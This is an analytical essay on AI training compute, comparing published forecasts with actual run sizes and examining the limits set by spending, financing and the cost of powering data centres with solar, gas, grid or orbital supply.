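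The error comes from the assumed split of the company's compute. For the 4×10^27 run, AI 2027 assumes that the leading company has 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its share, about 650,000, to train one model for eight months. It allows only 5–6% for research experiments. But according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A forecast can be accurate about a company's total spending and still be wrong by a factor of four about the compute used to train its largest model.

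### The forecasts against the record

The table gives the compute of the largest run in each forecast. It uses Cotra's and Cottier's yearly figures as mid-year values. Using them as start-of-year values would make the forecasts for September 2026 about 40% higher.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 4×10^26 | 7.5×10^26 | 1.4×10^27 |
| Cotra, with the price revised in 2022 | 3.8×10^27 | 7.1×10^27 | 1.3×10^28 |
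| Superforecasters (2022) | 3×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| Cottier (2023), with its price trend | 6×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 | 2.7×10^27 |
| AI 2027 (2025) | 1×10^27 | 4×10^27 | 2×10^28 |
| Largest known run | 5×10^26 | 9.4×10^26 | |

The next table splits each error for 2026 into its two factors, using 8×10^17 operations per dollar and a cost of $1.2 billion for GPT-6 Astra. A value of 2 means the forecast was twice the actual figure. The third column is the product of the first two, apart from rounding.

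| | Operations per dollar | Spending on the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cotra, with the price revised in 2022 | 6 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cottier (2023) | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| AI 2027 (2025) | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |

The split between price and spending is approximate because it ignores inflation and assumes 40% utilisation. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would move roughly a quarter from one factor to the other without changing their product. These details are too small to explain the large errors. Cotra's and Cottier's forecasts came close partly because their errors in price and spending offset each other, which can't be relied on to happen again.

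### How errors combine

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so errors in the logarithms add. If the two errors are independent, their variances add as well:

variance of log compute = variance of log operations per dollar + variance of log spending

Suppose operations per dollar grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year (41%), with a 90% interval from 0.10 to 0.20. Suppose spending grows at Cottier's 0.2, with his interval from 0.1 to 0.3. After ten years, operations per dollar have grown by 1.5 orders of magnitude, give or take 0.5, and spending by 2, give or take 1. With normally distributed errors, the half-widths combine as standard deviations do:

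√(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12

The median forecast is growth of 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,200-fold. The 90% interval runs from 240-fold to 42,000-fold. Multiplying the low ends of the two trends' ranges, and likewise the high ends, would give 100-fold to 100,000-fold. That is too wide, because both trends are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

Uncertainty about spending contributes 80% of the variance in the forecast. Halving the uncertainty about chip prices would reduce the half-width of the forecast interval only from 1.12 to 1.03, so a forecaster learns more from studying budgets than from refining the price trend.

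However, the errors are probably not independent. Strong demand for AI raises spending, but it also raises the price of chips, so a dollar buys fewer operations when developers have the most to spend. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a graphics processor rose about 30% in early 2026. At that price, a developer who triples its budget gets only 2.3 times as much of the same hardware. AI 2027 cut its expected improvement in operations per dollar to 1.2× for 2027 because it expected fierce competition for chips.

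A correlation of ρ adds 2 × ρ × the product of the two standard deviations to the variance. The table shows this for the example.

| Correlation between the errors | Half-width (orders of magnitude) | 90% interval for growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (high demand makes chips dearer) | 0.87 | 430× to 23,000× |
| 0 | 1.12 | 240× to 42,000× |
| +0.5 (a large market makes chips cheaper) | 1.32 | 150× to 67,000× |

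A negative correlation seems right for the next few years, while factories can't keep up with orders. Over a decade it could turn positive, since high spending pays for the research and factories that lower costs, and a collapse in spending would slow both. Assuming independence is a reasonable compromise for a ten-year forecast, though it remains an assumption.

The upper end of these intervals also implies spending well above Cottier's ceiling, whatever correlation is assumed. If spending grew a thousandfold from his $380 million, one run would cost $380 billion.

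### Why spending has to bend

Spending on AI computing can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, even if chips keep improving for many years, as they can. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is about 3% of US GDP, or almost 1% of the world's output, although not all of the money goes to American sites. If this spending grew 70% a year, as capital spending by the largest cloud companies has, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. At that rate, it would equal US GDP in 2033, assuming GDP grows 5% a year in cash terms.

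The industry already spends three times the share of GDP that Cotra and Cottier set as a ceiling, but their ceiling was for a single run. GPT-6 Astra's run cost about 0.5% of Cottier's $233 billion. If one run stayed at 2–3% of a developer's compute bill, a $233 billion run would imply a bill of around $10 trillion. Long before that, developers would have to slow down or devote a much larger share of their compute to one model. (The $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues project for the leading system of 2030 is the price of the whole machine, which would serve many runs.)

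A forecaster can be fairly sure that a trend will slow without knowing when. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated that if training compute kept doubling every three to four months, as it had in an older trend, a single training run would need all the suitable chips in the cloud by December 2025, or by December 2026 if there were ten times as many chips. Growth slowed well before reaching that ceiling. At the older rate, a tenfold error in estimating the ceiling moves the date by only a year, but at 70% a year it moves the date by more than four years, so the estimate of the ceiling matters much more when growth is slower.

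### Cash flow and borrowing

The nearest financial threshold is the point at which cloud companies' capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI compared the two for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow grew 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on which years are used to fit the trends. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter.

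Oracle passed the threshold first, and on these trends Microsoft wouldn't reach it until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

These companies can still be profitable when their capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow, because accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they then need savings, lenders or shareholders to fund further growth. If capital spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, and operations per dollar kept growing 40% a year, the computing power that these companies buy would grow 1.7× a year instead of 2.4×. Over four years, it would grow ninefold instead of 32-fold.

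So far, developers have raised outside financing for compute. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, new shares and leasing, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

AI developers have much shorter financial records than cloud companies, so they are a harder test of lenders' patience. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt:

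- **Chips.** Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
- **Buildings.** Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent it for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised partial support if Fluidstack stops paying.

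The interest rates partly reflect how much risk lenders saw. The largest block of debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. The gap is partly because the lenders without that support are also repaid last. They still lent billions while relying on little more than Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the chips.

### Will finance limit growth soon?

Epoch AI concludes from this case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Revenue growth supports that view, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, after lenders had arranged much of the debt. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reports that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet customer demand. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by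 taking a larger share of its chips. The analyst Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the new compute in 2026.

The first argument for an early limit is the scale of the plans. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a typical site, that would cost about $760 billion, 15 times the debt in the Anthropic case. The Information describes capital, rather than chips, as the main bottleneck. The guarantees also concentrate risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to cover Anthropic's debts while losing sales, which would make it less able to pay.

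Growth in total spending seems more likely to slow gradually over the next few years than to stop suddenly or continue at 70% a year. Even Patel, who is optimistic, expects capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, which could mean growth of only about 40% a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

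The largest training runs could keep growing for some time after total spending slows. A developer with a flat budget of $50 billion could raise spending on its largest run from $1.2 billion to $10 billion, a fifth of the total, leaving less for experiments and for serving customers. This would be a one-time eightfold increase that requires no improvement in chips.

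## Running AI data centres on solar power

A developer with enough money for a very large site still has to find electricity for it, and solar power could help if it gets the site running sooner. Solar panels sell for 9 cents per watt-peak, and factories could make twice as many as they ship. Even cheaper panels would do little to make computing cheaper, because panels are a small part of the cost of a solar power supply that runs day and night, and that supply usually costs much less than the computers.

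### A 1-gigawatt example

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 1 GW. In a sunny desert, a capacity factor of 25% is realistic, so 4 GW of panels would produce 1 GW on average. If two-thirds of the electricity passes through batteries that return 90% of it, the site needs 4.3 GW of panels, and more to cover short winter days.

Masdar, a state-owned developer, is building a plant of this size in Abu Dhabi, according to a PV Tech article on the project's financing. It is meant to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, using 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. The batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours. Cloudier places need more panels. Vernon, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, calculates that a 100-megawatt data centre needs 526 MW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, but 851 MW in San Antonio, Texas.

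The table uses Masdar's quantities and prices solar at $667 per kilowatt, the global average cost of a solar farm in 2025, and installed batteries at $100 per kilowatt-hour. Vernon, who runs a heat-storage company, wrote in 2025 that Chinese projects already paid less than this for batteries and that other countries should follow.

| Item | Quantity | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 5.2 GW | 9 cents per watt | $0.5 billion |
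| Rest of the solar farm | 5.2 GW | 58 cents per watt | $3.0 billion |
| Batteries | 19 GWh | $100 per kilowatt-hour | $1.9 billion |
| Total | | | $5.4 billion |

Masdar's budget is $6.1 billion, so the estimate is about right. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical AI site at $38 billion per gigawatt, about six times as much.

The plant also needs 34 square miles of land, one and a half times the area of Manhattan. This assumes 4.17 acres per megawatt for 5.2 GW of panels, the figure Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) use in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. Even at $10,000 an acre, the land would cost only about $0.2 billion, but a developer has to find that much land in one place.

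Panel supply is not a serious obstacle. The world's AI data centres probably had about 40 GW of capacity in November 2026. Running all of them on plants like Masdar's would take 208 GW of panels, which is less than a third of one year's shipments.

### Storage for cloudy weeks

Batteries sized for one night cannot carry a site through a week of bad weather. Suppose thick cloud cuts the output of the 5.2 GW of panels to 30% of normal for five days. They then supply 0.39 GW on average, and the site is short of 73 GWh in total. The developer has four ways to deal with this:

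- **More batteries.** Another 73 GWh would cost $7.3 billion, more than the whole original plant, and would sit idle most of the year.
- **More panels.** The site would need 13.3 GW to produce 1 GW under those clouds. The extra 8.1 GW would cost $5.4 billion.
- **Gas generators.** At the gas price and fuel consumption of one small plant that Newkirk and colleagues model, fuel for 73 GWh would cost about $6.5 million. The developer would also have to buy the generators.
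- **Switching chips off.** Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on an H100 at its rental price, $2.40. By their figures, a 1 GW site holds about 760,000 H100s, worth $44 million a day. Turning off 61% of them for five days would sacrifice about $130 million.

The extra batteries would cost more than $600 million a year, with the cost spread over 25 years at 7% interest. They would pay for themselves only if such a spell occurred about five times a year.

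Newkirk and colleagues simulated off-grid solar sites hour by hour at 4,317 locations in the continental United States, requiring each site to meet its full load in 99% of hours. The cost depended much more on the darkest five-day stretch than on the year's total sunshine. For example, a site in western Colorado and one in foggy northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but electricity would cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

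They also found that raising availability from 90% to 99% was worth the money almost everywhere, but that raising it to 99.9% was not worth it anywhere. Their simulations use a typical year's weather, which leaves out the worst storms. With actual weather from 2010 to 2023, the average cost was typically about 5% higher.

A solar-powered data centre needs fewer batteries if gas supplies a little of its energy. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, proposes getting 90% of the energy from solar and 10% from gas. The idea comes from a 2024 white paper by staff of the payments company Stripe and two energy firms. That paper found that a system with 44% renewable energy cost about as much as one that ran on gas alone, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024).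 Many data centres buy backup generators anyway, and the research firm Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of a site, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

Hydrogen might cover longer gaps, including the whole winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes making it with solar power in summer and storing it in underground salt caverns. That would limit sites to places with suitable salt deposits.

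### Energy's share of the cost of compute

In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. This includes energy, and the purchase price of the equipment is spread over its life. The next table adds the cost of 8.76 million megawatt-hours from different sources to an assumed $8 billion for everything except energy.

The prices for grid power and on-site gas are national estimates from Rabobank's research arm, cited in *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026). The Abu Dhabi figure spreads Masdar's budget over 25 years at 7% interest and adds upkeep and one battery replacement. The West Texas figures come from Newkirk and colleagues.

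| Source | Cost per megawatt-hour | Energy cost per year | Energy's share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, Abu Dhabi | $75 | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| American grid | $90–95 | $0.8 billion | 9% |
| On-site gas, United States | $100–165 | $0.9–1.4 billion | 10–15% |
| Off-grid solar and batteries, West Texas | $270–330 | $2.4–2.9 billion | 23–27% |

The two solar estimates differ by a factor of about four, partly because solar equipment and construction cost more in the United States and the Texas site has to get through long cloudy spells with no other supply. Newkirk and colleagues also include the equipment that distributes power around the campus. Masdar's plant has not started operating, so nobody yet knows how steadily it will deliver 1 GW. A developer in the United States should probably plan on a figure much closer to the Texas estimate, or add gas generation.

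The lower Texan figure is for a site that uses direct current throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the site needs no inverters and wastes less energy in conversion. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that this saves 18% on average, but some of the protective equipment is not yet on the market.

If panel prices halved again, a plant the size of Masdar's would cost about $230 million less, a saving of 0.5% on the combined cost of the power plant and the computing site. The yearly cost of computing would fall by about $20 million, or 0.2%. Even if an American site needed 10 GW of panels and paid 30 cents per watt, halving that price would lower its cost of computing by only a little over 1%. If the price-performance of chips improves 40% a year, it produces the same gain in about two weeks.

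Much cheaper solar farms would help somewhat more. Vernon describes how a solar array could cost as little as $100 per kilowatt under the most optimistic assumptions, with panels lying flat on simple racks and robots doing much of the installation. Daytime electricity would then cost about $5 per megawatt-hour. The site would still need batteries for the night, which at $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity add almost $50 to each megawatt-hour stored. If two-thirds of the energy were stored, electricity would average just under $40 per megawatt-hour, and computing would cost about 5% less than on grid power.

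### The value of an earlier start

A month of operation can be worth more than any plausible saving on energy. Newkirk and colleagues include this in what they call a speed-adjusted cost of energy:

adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + value of idle computing) / energy delivered

The analysis discounts all amounts to the present at 7% a year and values idle computing at $2.40 per chip for each hour until the power supply is ready. It assumes that solar and batteries take two years to build, a gas plant takes about four because of the wait for turbines, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five, depending on the region.

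Before the adjustment, the grid is usually the cheapest source. After it, off-grid solar with direct current is cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at 15%. If gas plants took only three years, solar would be cheapest at about 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

For a 1 GW data centre in West Texas, solar power costs about $1.6 billion a year more than grid power. A year of computing is worth $16 billion at $2.40 per chip-hour, so starting one year earlier pays for ten years of the extra energy cost.

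This calculation overstates the case for solar because it assumes the developer has already bought the chips. A developer that expects to wait can delay buying them and get better chips for the money. Subtracting the yearly cost of the site, about $9 billion, leaves roughly $7 billion as the value of starting a year earlier. A three-year head start is then worth about $19 billion, while the extra cost of solar over 25 years has a present value of about $18 billion. On these numbers, solar and the grid are almost equally good options. Solar would be clearly better in sunnier places with long waits for the grid, or for developers that value computing at well above the rental price.

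A larger gap in the comparison with gas is that Newkirk and colleagues considered only turbines that take years to arrive. Fowlie, an energy economist, points out that developers are buying whatever they can get quickly, including mobile generators, piston engines and turbines derived from jet engines. xAI reportedly got its first Colossus site running in 122 days this way. Building solar in two years is faster than waiting for a grid connection, but slower than using equipment that can be running within months.

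Small solar projects can also be built quickly. According to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, the cloud company Crusoe got an initial four modular data centres running on solar panels and batteries in about four months. They were available 99.2% of the time over seven months, and Crusoe is expanding the project to 24 modules. That record is evidence against The Texas Tribune's statement that batteries can't store enough energy to run a data centre on solar alone. But four modules are far smaller than a gigawatt campus, and seven months do not cover every season.

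### Obstacles to building solar

Cost estimates for solar usually assume that a developer can get the land, permits and equipment on schedule. Newkirk and colleagues assume that buying land causes no delay, and acknowledge that a long delay would weaken their case for solar. A single owner in a desert might sell 34 square miles quickly, but near a city the developer may have to deal with dozens of landowners and several local authorities. The white paper found room for about 1,200 GW of data centres powered by solar and gas in the American Southwest, so the country has enough land if developers are willing to build there.

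Winter limits the choice of location further, because solar output falls when days are short, and falls more at high latitudes. A developer in the northern United States has to buy enough panels to meet its needs in December, and those panels then produce far more than it needs in June. Training runs can take place almost anywhere, including in a remote desert, but the computers that serve users are harder to move away from them when they need quick replies.

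Trade barriers raise the cost of solar plants in the United States. Panels at 30 cents per watt instead of 9 would add $1.1 billion to the 1 GW plant, about 3% of the cost of the computing site. Delay is the greater risk, since a new tariff or export restriction could hold up panels or batteries while the chips sit unused. In December 2026, PV Tech was still explaining how American import rules under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds, would affect solar projects.

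Reinhardt, who supports off-grid solar, also describes operating problems. A 500 MW site needs about 5 million panels, and large solar farms in California, Texas and Australia have had electrical faults that forced grid operators to cut their output. Nobody has yet written software that can reliably run an off-grid plant of that size. He expects data centre operators, who are used to steady power from a utility, to demand proof before they trust anything else. He suggests starting with 1 MW and expanding to 100 MW in stages, deliberately causing failures along the way. A gigawatt project that followed his plan would come several years later.

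### What developers are building

So far, developers who supply their own power have mostly chosen gas. In 2026, two advocacy groups, the Better Data Center Project and Earthjustice, counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) adds that, on current proposals, renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from such projects by 2032.

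Other counts are similarly large. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 181 GW of gas capacity proposed alongside data centres worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States. The market research firm Cleanview counts over 115 GW at American data centres. Only 4.9 GW of this was operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Developers will probably never build much of the rest, because many announce more projects than they can finish and all of them are competing for the same turbines.

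Some off-grid gas projects have already had problems. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.5 GW Oracle campus, which could delay the project by years. A week later, a fault stopped the gas turbines at a small off-grid site in Virginia for 24 hours, and the site had to run on diesel generators.

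Fowlie finds it puzzling that developers choose gas even in West Texas, which has strong sun and cheap land. She guesses that speed matters most, since panels, inverters and batteries can all arrive late. Small gas generators are also easier to move than a solar farm, and xAI has already moved some from its first Colossus site to the second. The price of gas power does not seem to deter developers. Meta will reportedly pay $140–160 per megawatt-hour for power from two plants in Ohio, about 60% more than grid power costs nationally.

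Most AI computing will still rely at least partly on the grid. The Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power. It also attributes 87% of the company's American power in 2028 to gas and 11% to coal. It calculates these shares by assuming that gas and coal plants will raise their output to meet any new demand on the grid. Using the average mix instead would give a much lower combined share for gas and coal, because nuclear and renewable plants supply about 40% of American electricity.

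Grid power is usually cheaper than on-site power once a developer counts all the costs. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compares nine on-site technologies with grid power and concludes that "nothing beats the wire". An efficient gas plant produces electricity at $47 per megawatt-hour, but powering a complete site that relies on one costs about $114 per megawatt-hour, including standby charges.

The difficulty is the wait for a grid connection, which Fowlie puts at four to seven years. The International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that about a fifth of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay because of strain on grids. It also estimated that data centres of every kind used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW.

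Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI demand would take up about 2.5% of China's generating capacity, 5% of the United States', 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. The United States can therefore probably find the power if developers pay enough. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people thought. The rush to buy gas generators supports that view, since developers can use them to get power without the grid, although they are expensive and polluting.

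### Computing in orbit

Some companies propose to put the computers in orbit. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is above the clouds and in sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel there produces about 5.4 times as much energy as the same panel on the ground with a capacity factor of 25%, and the satellite needs few batteries. Google announced a research project of this kind, Suncatcher, in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

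Moving a data centre into orbit can save at most the cost of power and land on the ground, which is about $6 billion per gigawatt at Masdar's prices. If each kilowatt of computing needs 20 kilograms of panels, radiators, chips and structure, a gigawatt weighs 20,000 tonnes and would cost $30 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. Launch prices would have to fall to about $300 per kilogram for orbit to break even with the plant in Abu Dhabi, even if satellites cost no more to build than data centres. Google's engineers suggested that orbital computing could compete on energy costs at about $200 per kilogram, a price they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

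Orbit would break even with West Texas at a higher launch price, because the off-grid solar supply there costs about four times as much. But a developer who found Texas too expensive could build in a sunnier country or add gas power. Technicians also cannot replace failed chips in orbit. The strongest reason to build in orbit would be to avoid delays in getting land, permits and grid connections.

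### Sunlight as a long-run limit

In 2020, the researcher Carl Shulman considered on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium how much energy civilisation could get from the sun in the long run. He estimated that covering the Earth with solar panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells would supply over a thousand times as much energy as people now use.

The Earth's surface receives an average of about 185 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 94,000 terawatts (TW) in total. The best laboratory cells convert 39% of ordinary sunlight, so covering the whole surface with them would supply 37,000 TW, over 1,800 times the roughly 20 TW that people use. Today's panels, which are typically 23.5% efficient, would supply about 1,100 times present use. Covering a tenth of the land with today's panels would supply about 30 times present use.

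Those totals set a distant ceiling on AI computing. The power used by AI data centres, about 40 GW in late 2026, would have to grow 500,000-fold to reach 20,000 TW. At 65% a year, the middle of the range that EPRI forecast through 2030, that would take about 26 years. A forecaster can be sure that this growth rate will end before then, and long before solar panels cover the oceans.

### Twelve more doublings

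Shulman then calculated that a 5,000-fold rise in solar production would cut costs by a factor of about 15 with a learning rate of 20%, or about 75 with a learning rate of 30%. A 5,000-fold rise is log2(5,000), or 12.3, doublings. The table repeats the calculation and adds the 26% learning rate that VDMA found for 1976–2025.

| Learning rate | Fall in cost after a 5,000-fold rise | Panel price, starting from 9 cents per watt | Fall in cost after a 50,000-fold rise |
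|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16-fold | 0.58 cents | 33-fold |
| 26% | 40-fold | 0.22 cents | 110-fold |
| 30% | 80-fold | 0.11 cents | 260-fold |

Shulman's figures are correct to within rounding. The last column is included because the result depends on the starting point. Solar panels supplied perhaps 2% of the world's energy at the end of 2025, so a 5,000-fold rise would supply about 100 times present energy use. Reaching 1,000 times would take a 50,000-fold rise, or 15.6 doublings. Shulman seems to have started from a future world with 19 TW of panels, which he discusses just before. A 5,000-fold rise from that level would supply close to 1,000 times present use.

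The 12.3 doublings would take 27 years if each kept taking 2.2 years, as they have since 2003, but more than 20,000 years if shipments stayed at 706 GW a year.

Panels in their present form can't reach the lowest prices in the table. At today's 10 milligrams of silver per watt, a 5,000-fold rise would use about 160 million tonnes, nearly a hundred times as much as people have ever mined, so manufacturers would have to stop using silver. The cells would also still need protection from the weather. Two sheets of glass, each two millimetres thick, weigh 10 kilograms per square metre, or about 43 grams per watt. If the whole panel sold for 0.11 cents per watt, the glass would have to cost less than $26 a tonne, not much more than gravel. At 0.58 cents, the limit would be about $136 a tonne, which is more plausible but leaves nothing for the cells or the labour. Thin plastic films or much more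 efficient cells might get around this, but we can't tell from the experience curve whether they will.

A 5,000-fold rise means about 16,000 TW of panels. At today's efficiency, they would cover 68 million square kilometres, almost half of all land, even with no gaps between them. Ten times as many would not fit on the planet, so the thousandfold figure depends on both better cells and floating platforms at sea. Both would add costs that the experience curve for ordinary panels leaves out. Shulman expects higher costs at sea and in less sunny places, but argues that rising land prices could make such sites worthwhile.

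Solar production can keep doubling only if demand for electricity grows too. Shulman cites studies in which a 1% fall in the price of electricity raises household use by about 0.3–0.6% and industrial use by up to about 1% in the long run. If each doubling of production cuts the price by 20%, sales would have to rise by about 3% for each 1% fall in price to create the demand for the next doubling. If each doubling cuts the price by 30%, sales would still have to rise by almost 2%. Falling solar prices therefore can't drive 12 doublings by themselves. Shulman reaches the same conclusion, and says the extra demand would have to come from centuries of population growth or from AI and robots that expand the economy much faster.

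Energy makes up only about a fifth of the cost of solar panels in his example. If solar improvements halve the price of energy, panels become 10% cheaper to make. That lowers the price of energy a little more, which makes panels about another 1% cheaper, and the total saving from cheaper energy levels off at about 11%. Most of the remaining cost is labour and equipment, so costs could fall 80-fold only if machines did nearly all the work and other machines built those machines cheaply. An experience curve drawn from factories with human workers is weak evidence about such an economy, and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

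### Energy payback

Energy payback time is how long a panel has to run to produce the energy that went into making it. In 2020, Shulman put it at about a year for typical panels and less in good locations. Vernon cites a study in which panels with a capacity factor of only 12% return about 30 times the energy put into them. Over a 30-year life, that is also a payback time of about one year. At a capacity factor of 25%, it would be about six months.

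Payback time limits how fast solar power could expand on its own energy. If factories use a fixed share of the output of existing panels to make new ones, then

doubling time = payback time × ln 2 / share of output used

If a solar panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, panels that devoted all their output to making more panels would double in number every eight months, or every seven years if they devoted 10%. On the same assumption, making the 706 GW of panels shipped in 2025 took about as much energy as a quarter of the world's installed panels produce in a year.

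Shulman uses the energy payback time of solar panels to argue that a rapid expansion would not run short of energy. The financial payback time is several times longer, because investors also have to recover the cost of labour and equipment. At present, money limits growth before energy does. If AI and robots removed the need for human labour, energy might become the next limit, but with an energy payback time of a year or less, it would not hold growth back for long.

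He also suggests that payback times could fall to weeks or even days at extreme scales of production, noting that algae can reproduce in eight hours. This is much more speculative. Present furnaces use roughly 6 megajoules to make a kilogram of glass, so at a capacity factor of 25% an ordinary panel takes about 12 days to generate the energy used to make its glass, before counting the silicon, frame or wiring. A payback time of a few days would therefore need a panel with hardly any glass. Manufacturers could reach a few months with only the kinds of improvements they have already made, and reinvesting 20% of output would then let solar power double in about a year.
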